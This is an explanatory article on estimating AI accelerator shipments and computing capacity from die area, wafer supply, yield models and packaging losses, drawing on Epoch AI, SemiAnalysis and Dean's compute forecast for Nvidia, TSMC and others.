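# Estimating AI accelerator shipments from die area, wafer supply and performance per area

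## What is counted, and how a chip is made

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used one in 2023 and 2024; others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. The number of accelerators in the world and the performance of each limit how much AI computing anyone can do. Most of the companies that design accelerators do not publish how many they ship, so analysts have to estimate the number from other evidence. Much of that evidence is physical, namely how much silicon the factories process and how many good chips they get from it.

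Companies publish incomplete data on their shipments. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware and models, Google discloses no TPU volumes, and AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. Nvidia publishes revenue every quarter but only occasionally gives a unit total, as a round number. The annual report of Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, does include the number of units made and sold, but that total combines data-centre chips with small embedded ones.

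### From wafer to server

Nvidia's engineers designed the H100 for one process node, meaning one generation of manufacturing technology. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the factory supplies chip designers with a kit of rules for the node. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes nearly all leading accelerators. It gives its nodes names such as N7, N5 and N3, where a lower number means more densely packed transistors. Because the H100 is designed for 4N, a member of the N5 family, extra wafers on the N3 lines don't increase its supply.

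A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across. The factory coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this through hundreds of steps, building the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. The machines process each wafer whole, so the industry measures factory output in wafers, whether each one holds a few dozen large chips or many hundreds of small ones.

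The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, close to the largest the equipment can print, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 850 square millimetres. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes roughly one to four weeks. Some dies have defects, and the share that pass is the die yield, which depends heavily on die size.

A working die needs memory close beside it before it can become a finished product. Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory dies on top of one another. TSMC joins logic and memory in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than a circuit board could hold. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's B300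 has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks of twelve memory dies each, for a total of 96 memory dies.

Interposers also come on 300 mm wafers, and the industry states CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. A report that TSMC will add thousands of wafers of capacity may therefore refer to logic or packaging wafers, and the two figures are not interchangeable.

When packaging fails, TSMC loses both the logic die and the memory attached to it. The packaging yield is the share of packages that survive. These go through final tests, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. CoWoS and testing together take about eight weeks. The finished package is the accelerator that a customer buys and the unit that analysts normally count.

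Nvidia and other manufacturers, such as Dell and Supermicro, then mount the packages in servers, often eight to a server or 72 to a rack. These steps may happen far apart. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that TSMC was producing Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, in Arizona. TrendForce (2025) noted that the servers were being assembled in Texas and the networking equipment in California.

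These steps take time, so any comparison of wafers with sales has to account for the delay. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished, with a range of eight to fourteen weeks. On that assumption, roughly 75% of the wafers used for one quarter's sales were finished in the previous quarter. A wafer that TSMC finished in late November 2025, for example, probably went into accelerators sold in 2026.

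### Four counts that look alike

The number of chips Nvidia made last year could reasonably mean at least four things: dies made, packages finished, packages sold, or the computing capacity of those packages expressed as an equivalent number of H100s. People use "chip" for the first three, and sometimes write the fourth as though it were a count of objects.

An H100 package has one large logic die, so counting dies gives the same number as counting packages. A B200, from the Blackwell generation, has two. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the four largest cloud companies had bought 1.3 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, in its peak year of 2024, and 3.6 million Blackwells so far in 2025. But Nvidia had just begun counting each Blackwell as two GPUs, as NBC Miami (2025) pointed out. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) breaks the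 Blackwell figure down into 1.8 million packages containing 3.6 million dies. Counted in packages, purchases had risen by about 40 percent, but a reader who compared Huang's two figures directly would conclude that they had nearly tripled. Multiplying 3.6 million by the performance of a whole B200 would also give twice the actual computing capacity.

It is easy to mistake a count of dies for a count of packages. In October 2025 Nvidia showed a slide with a figure of six million Blackwell GPUs, which Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, reported as six million GPUs shipped. Epoch AI reads the figure as three million packages, because small print on the slide defined Blackwell as two GPUs per chip. Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages, at least in its product names, so figures from 2025 need the most care. It first called its Vera Rubin rack NVL144,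 after the number of dies, and later renamed it NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

The gap between packages finished and packages sold is usually smaller, though export controls have at times made it large. Cambricon made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, or 8 percent fewer. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200s (an H100 with more memory) at the end of 2025, a year in which it sold some 4.5 million accelerators. Earlier that year, new US restrictions had left it with a stock of H20s, a weakened model for the Chinese market, which it could no longer sell there. Epoch AI estimates from the resulting write-down that this stock was 600,000 to 700,000 units. These unsold chips used wafers, memory and packaging, but a count based on sales revenue leaves them out unless they are later sold. Epoch AI's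 *AI Chip Sales* is meant to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, including some that are not yet running because they are waiting for a data centre.

The H100-equivalent (H100e), by contrast, measures capacity. To calculate it, an analyst divides a chip's peak performance by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Estimators differ slightly on which number format to use for peak performance, but the choice makes little difference for most chips. All of them use theoretical performance, which ignores the effects of memory, networking and software.

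Comparing chipmakers by units can give quite different results from comparing them by H100e. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In computing capacity, Huawei's estimated 880,000 H100e is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The two measures can also grow at different rates. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of TPUs by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined capacity doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

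Estimators also have to decide which chips to count, a choice that affects unit totals much more than capacity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts only chips above a threshold set just below Nvidia's A100 of 2020. A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000, compared with about 15,800 for the H100, and at least a fifth of the H100's performance per unit of area. Strictly applied, this rule excludes the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, whereas Epoch AI includes it. Analysts put H20 shipments in 2024 at around a million, so the two unit counts differ by that amount. Those chips add only about 150,000 H100e of capacity, or 3 percent of the 5 million H100e that Dean estimates for worldwide production that year.

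### The two identities

Most supply-side estimates rest on two pieces of arithmetic. One of them gives a number of accelerators:

> units = wafers × working dies per wafer × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

"Wafers" means logic wafers made on the accelerator's process node and used for that accelerator, which are a small part of what TSMC processes. "Working dies per wafer" is the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer multiplied by the share that pass their tests. Packaging yield accounts for packages that fail at the CoWoS stage, and the last factor converts the number of dies into the number of accelerators.

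Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 wafers yield 50 working dies each and 96 percent of packages survive. Those wafers produce 480,000 accelerators if each needs one die, but only 240,000 if each needs two. A designer that moves from one die to two can therefore report flat or falling unit shipments while using more silicon.

The same equation works backwards. Anyone who knows the units, perhaps from revenue, can divide by the yields and find how many wafers they must have taken:

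> wafers = units × dies per package ÷ (working dies per wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced chip production goes into accelerators by starting from its own sales estimates, adding chips that designers had made but not sold, and converting the total into logic wafers. An analyst cannot use wafer numbers derived from sales to check those sales, because converting them back into chips only returns the original figure. The check needs wafer data from another source, such as TSMC's own accounts or reports of its capacity.

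The other identity gives capacity directly:

> computing capacity = silicon area × performance density

Silicon area is the total area of the logic dies, excluding memory and interposers. Performance density is the computing performance per square millimetre. For the H100, it is about 19.4 TPP per square millimetre (15,800 TPP divided by 814 square millimetres). Dean measures area in H100-sized dies and density as a multiple of the H100's, so their product is in H100e. The table's figures for 2025 onwards were projections when Dean published them in April 2025.

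| Year | Silicon area (millions of H100-sized dies) | Performance density (H100 = 1) | Capacity produced (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| 2024 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1.22 | 11 |
| 2026 | 16 | 1.64 | 25 |
| 2027 | 25 | 2.4 | 60 |

Area times density gives output, apart from some rounding (16 times 1.64 is really 26). Density starts below 1 because the average accelerator of 2023 was worse than an H100. In Dean's figures, annual output rises thirtyfold between 2023 and 2027, because the area of silicon processed grows a little over eightfold and the computing from each square millimetre grows about 3.6-fold. Wafers, packaging and memory constrain the growth in area, while density depends on process nodes and chip design, so a forecaster can project each separately, using different evidence.

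Working in area also avoids the Blackwell confusion, because the measure doesn't depend on how many dies make a chip. A B200 counts as about two H100-sized pieces of silicon. But area cannot give the number of accelerators, which is the figure that companies announce and customers order.

### Who makes the estimates

Dean wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wanted to know how much computing power a leading AI company might have. Dean uses the capacity estimate to derive the size of future training runs and, eventually, a projection that by the end of 2027 one company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 percent of its hardware. The group's timelines still depend on computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will take over software engineering by estimating the "effective compute"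 required, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects each world region's share of AI computing, also draws heavily on Dean's numbers, so any error in them carries over to its projections.

Epoch AI mainly studies the recent past. It maintains one dataset of chip sales and another of the wafers, packaging and memory that the chips consumed. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the second. Epoch AI says it wants to understand AI progress and its effects on society, and is not interested in financial analysis. It is best known for its estimates of growth rates. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total stock of computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*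 finds that the capacity designers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the semiconductor supply chain, and analysts at banks such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan write largely for investors and the industry. Epoch AI relies on both, but treats the banks' figures with some caution. The outside analysts it consulted on Cambricon do not publish the models behind their figures, so Epoch AI uses those figures only to corroborate its own.

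Policy analysts use the numbers to quantify trade-offs. After the US government allowed some H200 sales to China in January 2026, the think tank IFP calculated that for each H200 exported, Nvidia forgoes B200 production with 1.7 times the H200's processing performance.

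## How many working dies a wafer yields

An outsider can roughly estimate how many good dies come from each wafer by using geometry to calculate how many fit and simple probability to estimate how many have no defects. TSMC doesn't publish either number for its customers' chips. Reasonable estimates for a die the size of the H100's range from under 30 good dies per wafer to more than 50, so a million H100s might have taken anywhere from 20,000 to 36,000 wafers.

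### Fitting rectangles on a disc

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing that by the H100's 814 gives 86.8, but the true number is well below this, because dies are rectangular and many of those at the edge would be incomplete. Chip buyers correct for the edge with a standard formula for gross dies, meaning whole dies before anyone checks them for defects. AnySilicon, a website for the chip industry, offers a free calculator that works this way:

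> gross dies = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term allows for incomplete dies. It divides the wafer's circumference, πd, by the diagonal of a square die, √(2S), which gives roughly the number of dies that would fit corner to corner around the edge.

For the H100 the formula gives 86.8 minus 23.4, or about 63 gross dies. For a die of 400 square millimetres it gives 176.7 minus 33.3, or about 143. The smaller die has a little under half the area, but nearly 2.3 times as many fit on a wafer because smaller rectangles leave less unused space along the curved edge.

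The outermost ring of a wafer is also of little use, because factories control the thickness of deposited films well across the centre but often poorly near the edge (Leachman, 2014, *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, university course notes). Epoch AI allows for 3 mm of edge loss, which reduces the diameter in the formula to 294 mm and lowers the count from 63 to about 60 for the H100 and from 143 to 137 for the smaller die.

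The formula is an approximation. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several such formulas with exact counts and found that they can be accurate enough with the right coefficients, but that the die's proportions matter as well as its area. For the H100, the standard formula gives 63 dies, which is probably a few too low. If the die measures 26 by 31.3 mm, a straight grid with one die at the centre of the wafer holds 67 whole dies, even excluding the outer 3 mm. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives 72 for a die of this size. The calculations below use 63 unless otherwise stated.

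A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, and each rectangle can be at most 26 by 33 mm, an area known as the field or reticle limit. Designers therefore can't avoid the edge problem by making one enormous die. The H100 already fills about 95 percent of the limit, so a designer who wants more silicon in one accelerator normally has to use two dies, as Nvidia did with the B200.

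### From defects to yield

A defect is a physical flaw that makes a circuit fail, such as a particle that shorts two wires or a pinhole in an insulating layer. Defect density is the average number of defects per square centimetre. TSMC said in August 2020 that its N5 process had reached about 0.10 to 0.11 and that it expected to get below 0.10 the next quarter (Cutress, 2020, *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*). The H100's 4N process belongs to the same family. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 8.14 square centimetres has 0.814 defects on average.

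The simplest way to turn that average into a yield is the Poisson model. It treats defects as points that land independently of one another, with the same density everywhere, and counts a die as dead if even one lands on it. With A for the die's area and D for the defect density, the share of dies with no defects is:

> yield = e^(−AD)

That gives a yield of 44 percent for the H100 and 67 percent for the 400 square millimetre die. An 800 square millimetre die works only if both of its 400 square millimetre halves are free of defects, so its yield is the square of the smaller die's yield.

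Fewer large dies fit on a wafer, and a smaller share of them work. A wafer of H100s has about 28 defect-free dies, while a wafer of the smaller dies has about 96. Roughly doubling the die area therefore cuts the number of defect-free dies by a factor of 3.4. It also reduces their total area, from about 38,000 square millimetres per wafer to 23,000.

The number of good dies falls faster than area rises, but the yield percentage falls by only a third in this example. With twice as many defects, yield would be 45 percent for the small die and 20 percent for the H100, so the percentage would also fall by a larger factor than area rises. A wafer would then have 64 defect-free small dies but only 12 defect-free H100s. Small dies are therefore most attractive to a designer with a defect-prone process, and Huawei has moved towards them.

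### What happens when defects cluster

Leachman notes that defects tend to cluster, and that their density varies from chip to chip, wafer to wafer and batch to batch. Clustering raises the yield for a given average density, because five defects that land on the same die ruin one die instead of five. The Poisson model therefore tends to underestimate the yield of large dies.

B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this by letting the density itself vary. In the version that now has Murphy's name, the density can be anything from zero to twice the average, with values near the average the most likely (a triangular distribution). The yield is then:

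> yield = [(1 − e^(−AD)) / AD]²

The negative binomial model is more flexible. It uses another distribution for the density, the gamma distribution, and adds a cluster parameter, α, which is small when defects cluster strongly:

> yield = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

With α at 10 or more, this is practically the Poisson model. At about 5 it is close to Murphy's model, and at 1 it matches the Seeds model, in which most areas have few defects and a few have a great many. Engineers have to estimate α from factory data. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors.

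The table applies all four to the two dies, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

| Model | Yield, 400 mm² die | Yield, 814 mm² die | Defect-free 814 mm² dies out of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 67% | 44% | 28 |
| Murphy | 68% | 47% | 29 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 69% | 51% | 32 |
| Seeds (α = 1) | 71% | 55% | 35 |

The choice of yield model changes the estimate for the H100 by up to a quarter but hardly affects the one for the smaller die. Leachman recommends the negative binomial model for large dies if there is data to set α, and says engineers frequently use Murphy's model when there isn't. He also considers the Poisson model accurate when the average number of defects per die is below one. The H100 averages 0.814, just inside that limit, although its area is more than thirty times that of what he calls a small die.

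Engineers often calculate a published defect density backwards from a measured yield, so the result depends on the yield model they use. If half of all H100-sized dies were free of defects, the Poisson model would put the density at 0.085 per square centimetre, while Seeds's would put it at 0.123. Using a density from one model in another will give the wrong yield. Cutress reports TSMC's figures without saying which model they came from.

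Some dies fail for reasons that have little to do with scattered defects. A machine may process part of a wafer wrongly, or a film may be too thin near the edge. Leachman calls these systematic losses and accounts for them by multiplying the random-defect yield by a separate factor. In a survey of chip factories in 2002 and 2003, Leachman and Neil Berglund found that systematic losses were about as large as those from random defects. The processes were far older than N5, so the proportion may be quite different now, but a yield calculated from random defects alone is still likely to be somewhat too high. Other dies work but run too slowly to meet the specification. MIT OpenCourseWare counts these under "parametric yield", which none of the four formulas covers.

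Factories also scrap some whole wafers, through mishandling or a skipped step, and the share that survive is the line yield. The estimate here needs no adjustment for line yield because it starts from the wafers TSMC has shipped, which exclude the scrapped ones. An estimate that starts from the number of wafers entering the factory would have to include it.

### Where 28 per wafer may come from

Dean writes in a footnote that each TSMC N3 or N5 wafer could produce "about 28 functioning H100-sized chips", but gives no yield model or defect density. The figure matches the simplest calculation. The standard formula gives 63 gross dies per wafer, and the Poisson model with 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 44 percent, or about 28 working dies.

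This is a reconstruction, and Dean may have reached the number differently. Other inputs give the same result. For example, 67 gross dies and a defect density of 0.107, which is within the range TSMC reported in 2020, also leave 28 clean dies. Still, the match suggests that 28 is most plausibly the number of dies with no defects, on a process about as clean as N5 was in its first year of volume production.

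N5 was no longer new by the time TSMC was making H100s in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a chart TSMC showed in April 2025 of defect density over time for four generations of its processes. Density fell considerably in all four as production increased, and N5 had the steepest early fall. TSMC attributes such improvement to making more wafers of more products, which exposes problems sooner. Cutting the density from 0.1 to 0.07 would raise the Poisson estimate from 28 clean dies to 36, and cutting it to 0.05 would raise the estimate to 42. These lower densities are plausible but not established, because there is no good public figure for N5 in 2023 or 2024, and Cerebras was still using 0.1 in January 2025, describing it as the reported rate.

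Epoch AI's figures are mostly higher than Dean's. It puts die yields on advanced nodes at 50 to 85 percent, decreasing with die area, which would give 32 to 54 good dies out of 63 gross dies. The upper end can hardly apply to the H100, since the range also covers much smaller dies. For the B200, whose two dies measure about 800 square millimetres each, Epoch AI uses 40 to 70 percent, with 60 percent the most likely. The same yields would give 25 to 44 good dies for the H100, with a central estimate of 38, about a third more than Dean's.

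Dean's 44 percent is below the general range but within the range for large dies. Dean and Epoch AI may be measuring different things, however, because Epoch AI counts the dies that pass testing, and a die with defects can still pass.

Dean's forecast depends little on the figure of 28 good dies per wafer. Dean uses it to show that AI accelerators took only about 3 percent of TSMC's N3 and N5 output in 2023, so wafers were not what limited production. If each wafer yields more than 28 good dies, accelerators needed even fewer wafers, which strengthens the argument. The error would matter more to an analyst who used 28 to convert a known number of wafers into H100s, because it would make the total wrong by the same proportion.

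### Selling dies that have defects

A large AI chip consists mostly of repeated blocks, and its designer can include more of them than the product needs. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 shows a full chip with 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do most of the computing. The main version, for servers, has only 132 enabled, according to the launch specifications in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. If one SM is defective, Nvidia can switch it off and still sell the chip at its full specification.

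Parts other than the SMs also have spare capacity. Wccftech lists 10 of the 12 memory controllers, 50 of the 60 megabytes of cache, and five of the six possible HBM stacks as active. A defect in an unused controller therefore need not make the die unusable.

These spares rescue many dies because most defective dies have very little wrong with them. Under the Poisson model, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the 63 dies on a wafer divide up as follows:

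| Defects on the die | Dies per wafer |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| One | 23 |
| Two | 9 |
| Three or more | 3 |

Of the 35 defective dies, 23 have a single defect. If that defect is in an SM, Nvidia can use the die as if it had no defects. Cerebras says the H100 can tolerate defects in up to 12 SMs. The true margin may be smaller, because the specifications group SMs in pairs, with 66 of 72 pairs enabled. Six defects in different pairs could use up all the spares, but hardly any die would have that many.

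The sellable yield depends more on how much of the die has no spare. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and internal wiring take up perhaps as much as half of a chip like this, and points out that designers can make those parts tolerant of defects too. Nvidia hasn't published the figure. For a rough calculation, suppose a defect ruins the die only if it lands on a part that has no spare. The Poisson formula then applies to that vulnerable area instead of the whole die. If half the die is vulnerable, the sellable yield is 67 percent, or 42 dies out of 63. If only a quarter is, the yield is 82 percent, or 51 dies.

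So with the same process and number of defects, a wafer with 28 clean dies can yield 42 or 51 saleable ones. This calculation leaves out systematic losses and slow chips, which would lower the numbers. Defect clustering leaves more dies clean, but a dense cluster can also ruin a die that would have survived one or two separate defects.

Cerebras competes with Nvidia, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a processor the size of a whole wafer, which is an extreme case of the method. The chip covers 46,225 square millimetres and would have about 46 defects at the same density. Under the Poisson model, the chance of a chip with no defects is roughly one in a hundred billion billion. Cerebras can still sell the chip because it divides it into 970,000 cores of about 0.05 square millimetres each and enables only 900,000 of them. A defect disables about 0.05 square millimetres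 of silicon, compared with about 6 on an H100.

Dies with too many faults for the main H100 can sometimes be used in a lower-spec version. The version on a standard PCIe card has only 114 SMs enabled, and Spheron, a cloud provider, says Nvidia uses it for dies that can't reliably run the main version's 132. Those cards still count as H100s, so Nvidia can sell more H100 dies than meet the main specification.

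### Good dies lost in packaging

TSMC loses few good H100 dies in packaging. Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S, the older form of CoWoS that TSMC used for the H100, at 95 to 99 percent, so 40 good dies become at least 38 accelerators. Blackwell needs a newer form, CoWoS-L, which had lower yields at first. A change to one of the chip's masks solved the main problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 still assumes a packaging yield between 65 and 95 percent.

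Each B200 package that fails wastes two good logic dies and 192 gigabytes of memory. To deliver 100 working B200s at a packaging yield of 95 percent, TSMC has to start about 105 packages, using 211 good dies. At 65 percent, it has to start 154 packages, using 308. More than a third of those 308 dies are scrapped, and the die yield doesn't include that loss. At that packaging yield, an estimate based only on wafer count and die yield would overstate B200 output by about half.

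TSMC tests dies before packaging them, so a bad die can normally be discarded without wasting a good one. This means the die yield doesn't have to be squared for an accelerator that needs two dies. With a die yield of 60 percent, pairing untested dies would produce two good dies only 36 percent of the time. With testing, 60 percent of the silicon remains usable, and good dies are at risk from their neighbours only during packaging.

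Packaging losses now appear to be small even for very large packages. In May 2026 a TSMC vice president said that yields had passed 98 percent for packages 5.5 times the size of the lithography field (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, 2026). In August another TSMC executive said that yields were consistently above 98 percent across several customers' AI chips, and as high as 99 percent for some (TrendForce, *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*, 2026). These are TSMC's claims about its own product, and they are weak evidence about the first Blackwells of 2024. For chips made in 2026, though, a packaging yield of 65 percent looks much too low. The number of packages that fit on a CoWoS wafer affects packaging capacity but not the number of dies lost.

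### A range for the H100

The evidence is consistent with about 25 to 55 sellable H100-sized dies per wafer. The low end applies Epoch AI's most pessimistic yield for a large die, 40 percent, to 63 gross dies. The high end assumes 67 gross dies with only a quarter of each die vulnerable to defects, which makes 82 percent of them sellable. Packaging, which has a yield of 95 to 99 percent, then loses at most one or two dies per wafer, or three if the wafer had a very good yield.

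The middle of the range has better support than either end. Epoch AI's central yield of 60 percent gives 38 to 40 working dies, depending on whether 63 or 67 fit on the wafer. The calculation that treats half the die as vulnerable to defects gives 42 to 45, before subtracting systematic losses and slow chips. About 40 is therefore a reasonable single figure for a mature N5-family process. Dean's 28 is a fair estimate of the number of perfect dies, but probably too low for the number Nvidia could sell. For 10,000 wafers of H100s, the difference between 28 and 40 is 120,000 accelerators, before packaging losses.

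## How many wafers there are, and how many go to accelerators

TSMC publishes each process node's share of its revenue but not the number of wafers it makes on each node, so analysts estimate that number by dividing the node's revenue by a likely price per wafer. By this method, TSMC made about 2.2 million wafers on its N5 and N3 families in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025. Accelerators used roughly a tenth of these or less, and wafer supply probably did not limit accelerator production in those years. In 2026, TSMC's N3 wafers ran short.

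### Dividing revenue by price

TSMC reports revenue from the N3 family as "3-nanometer" and from the N5 family as "5-nanometer". In the fourth quarter of 2025, its total revenue was $33.73 billion, and 3 nm provided 28 percent of wafer revenue and 5 nm 35 percent. Wafer revenue is smaller than total revenue because TSMC also earns money from packaging and other services. Epoch AI puts the quarter's wafer revenue at $8.01 billion for 3 nm and $10.08 billion for 5 nm, which implies that wafers brought in about 85 percent of total revenue. Applying the 28 percent share to total revenue would therefore overstate the number of 3 nm wafers by 18 percent.

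TSMC doesn't publish its prices either. Epoch AI uses a low, a median and a high price for each node, with about a 5 percent chance that the true price lies below the low one and the same chance that it lies above the high one. For the last quarter of 2025, they give these counts:

| Price assumption | 3 nm wafers | 5 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Low ($17,000 and $16,000) | 471,000 | 630,000 |
| Median ($20,000 and $17,500) | 400,000 | 576,000 |
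| High ($22,000 and $19,000) | 364,000 | 531,000 |

The median prices give 976,000 wafers for the two nodes together. Since the revenue is fixed, the count ranges from 895,000 at the highest prices to 1.1 million at the lowest. Epoch AI also lists a median of $18,500 for the 4 nm versions of N5, which Nvidia uses. If all the 5 nm wafers had sold at that price, there would have been about 5 percent fewer of them.

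SemiAnalysis has its own counts of 3 nm wafers for 2025, and Epoch AI compares them with its own. Dividing the revenue by SemiAnalysis's counts also shows what price would make the two agree:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
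| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's wafer count is higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter, and about 8 percent higher over the year. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be too low for some quarters, because the average price changes with the mix of customers and N3 variants. SemiAnalysis's counts imply an average price of about $21,600 for the year, near the top of Epoch AI's range. Those counts come from a proprietary model that may also use TSMC's revenue, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two methods were fully independent.

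Reported factory capacity provides a check on the revenue method. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean news report citing Taiwanese press, puts 3 nm capacity at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 360,000 to 390,000 a quarter. This range includes SemiAnalysis's 385,000 and is a little below Epoch AI's 400,000. The revenue method therefore seems accurate to within about 10 percent for 3 nm in 2025. No similar comparison is available for 5 nm, which still accounted for more of the wafers.

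Epoch AI estimates worldwide wafer production at 5 nm and below by dividing TSMC's output by TSMC's share of the total, which Epoch AI assumes is 90 percent, with a range of 85 to 95. This gives about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. These totals exclude the older-generation wafers that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes for Huawei.

### The 3 percent calculation for 2023

Dean used the same method for 2023, the first full year of H100 sales. From TSMC's revenue and prices, Dean estimated that it had made about 2.5 million N5 and N3 wafers. At 28 working H100-sized chips per wafer, the figure that the previous section traced to dies with no defects at all, the calculation is:

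> 2.5 million wafers × 28 chips per wafer = 70 million H100-sized chips

Dean assumed that the accelerators sold that year took as much silicon as 2 million H100s. Two million out of 70 million is a little under 3 percent.

The count of 2.5 million wafers for 2023 looks too high. Epoch AI's prices give only about 2.2 million for 2024, when TSMC earned some $41 billion from the two nodes. TSMC almost certainly earned less from them in 2023, because N3 was still new. Revenue from 3 nm was only $1.45 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and reached $6.01 billion in the fourth. Even if every quarter of 2023 had been as good as the first quarter of 2024, when the two nodes together brought in $7.5 billion, 2.5 million wafers would imply an average price of about $12,000, well below the $16,000 that is the lowest price Epoch AI considers for 5 nm.

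At Epoch AI's median prices, the same revenue would correspond to about 1.7 million wafers. With 28 chips from each, TSMC could have made 47 million H100-sized chips, and accelerators' share would have been just over 4 percent. But Nvidia could probably sell more than 28 chips per wafer. With 40 per wafer, capacity returns to 67 million chips and the share to 3 percent, so the changes to Dean's two doubtful inputs nearly cancel out.

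The 2 million is also a rough figure. Dean's main table has 3 million H100-sized dies for 2023, which would raise the share to just over 4 percent of Dean's 70 million. But many of that year's accelerators were A100s and other chips made on older nodes, which used no N5 or N3 wafers. Dean estimates that Nvidia shipped 650,000 actual H100s in 2023. At 28 per wafer, they needed about 23,000 wafers, or less than 1 percent of 2.5 million.

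So the true share could have been between about 1 and 6 percent. This makes little difference for Dean's purpose, because even at 6 percent accelerators would have used only a small part of TSMC's advanced wafers.

### Shares in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's estimates for later years cover accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The four designers used roughly 177,000 advanced logic wafers in 2024, about 7 percent of the supply, and roughly 380,000 in 2025, about 10 percent. Their wafer use more than doubled, but their share rose by less than half because total supply was also growing fast.

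Most of these wafers went to Nvidia. Its share of the total supply rose from 5.4 percent in 2024 to 7.4 percent, or about 283,000 wafers, in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four accelerator designers combined.

The assumed wafer price has little effect on these shares. If 3 nm wafers cost $21,600 in 2025, as SemiAnalysis's counts imply, the world made about 100,000 fewer 3 nm wafers than Epoch AI estimates. This raises accelerators' share from 10 percent to just over 10.2 percent. Errors in die yield matter much more. If each wafer gave a quarter fewer working dies than Epoch AI assumes, the four designers would have needed a third more wafers, and their share would have been above 13 percent.

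### From wafers to B200s

In February 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast how many wafers each AI processor would use that year. It expected AI processors to use 688,000 wafers in total, with Nvidia using 535,000 of them, including 220,000 for the B200 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*).

With 28 working dies per wafer, 220,000 wafers provide 6.2 million dies, enough for 3.1 million two-die B200s. With 45 per wafer, they provide 9.9 million dies, enough for 5.0 million B200s. A packaging yield of 95 percent would lower these totals to 2.9 million and 4.7 million. The difference of nearly 2 million chips between the two cases comes entirely from die yield.

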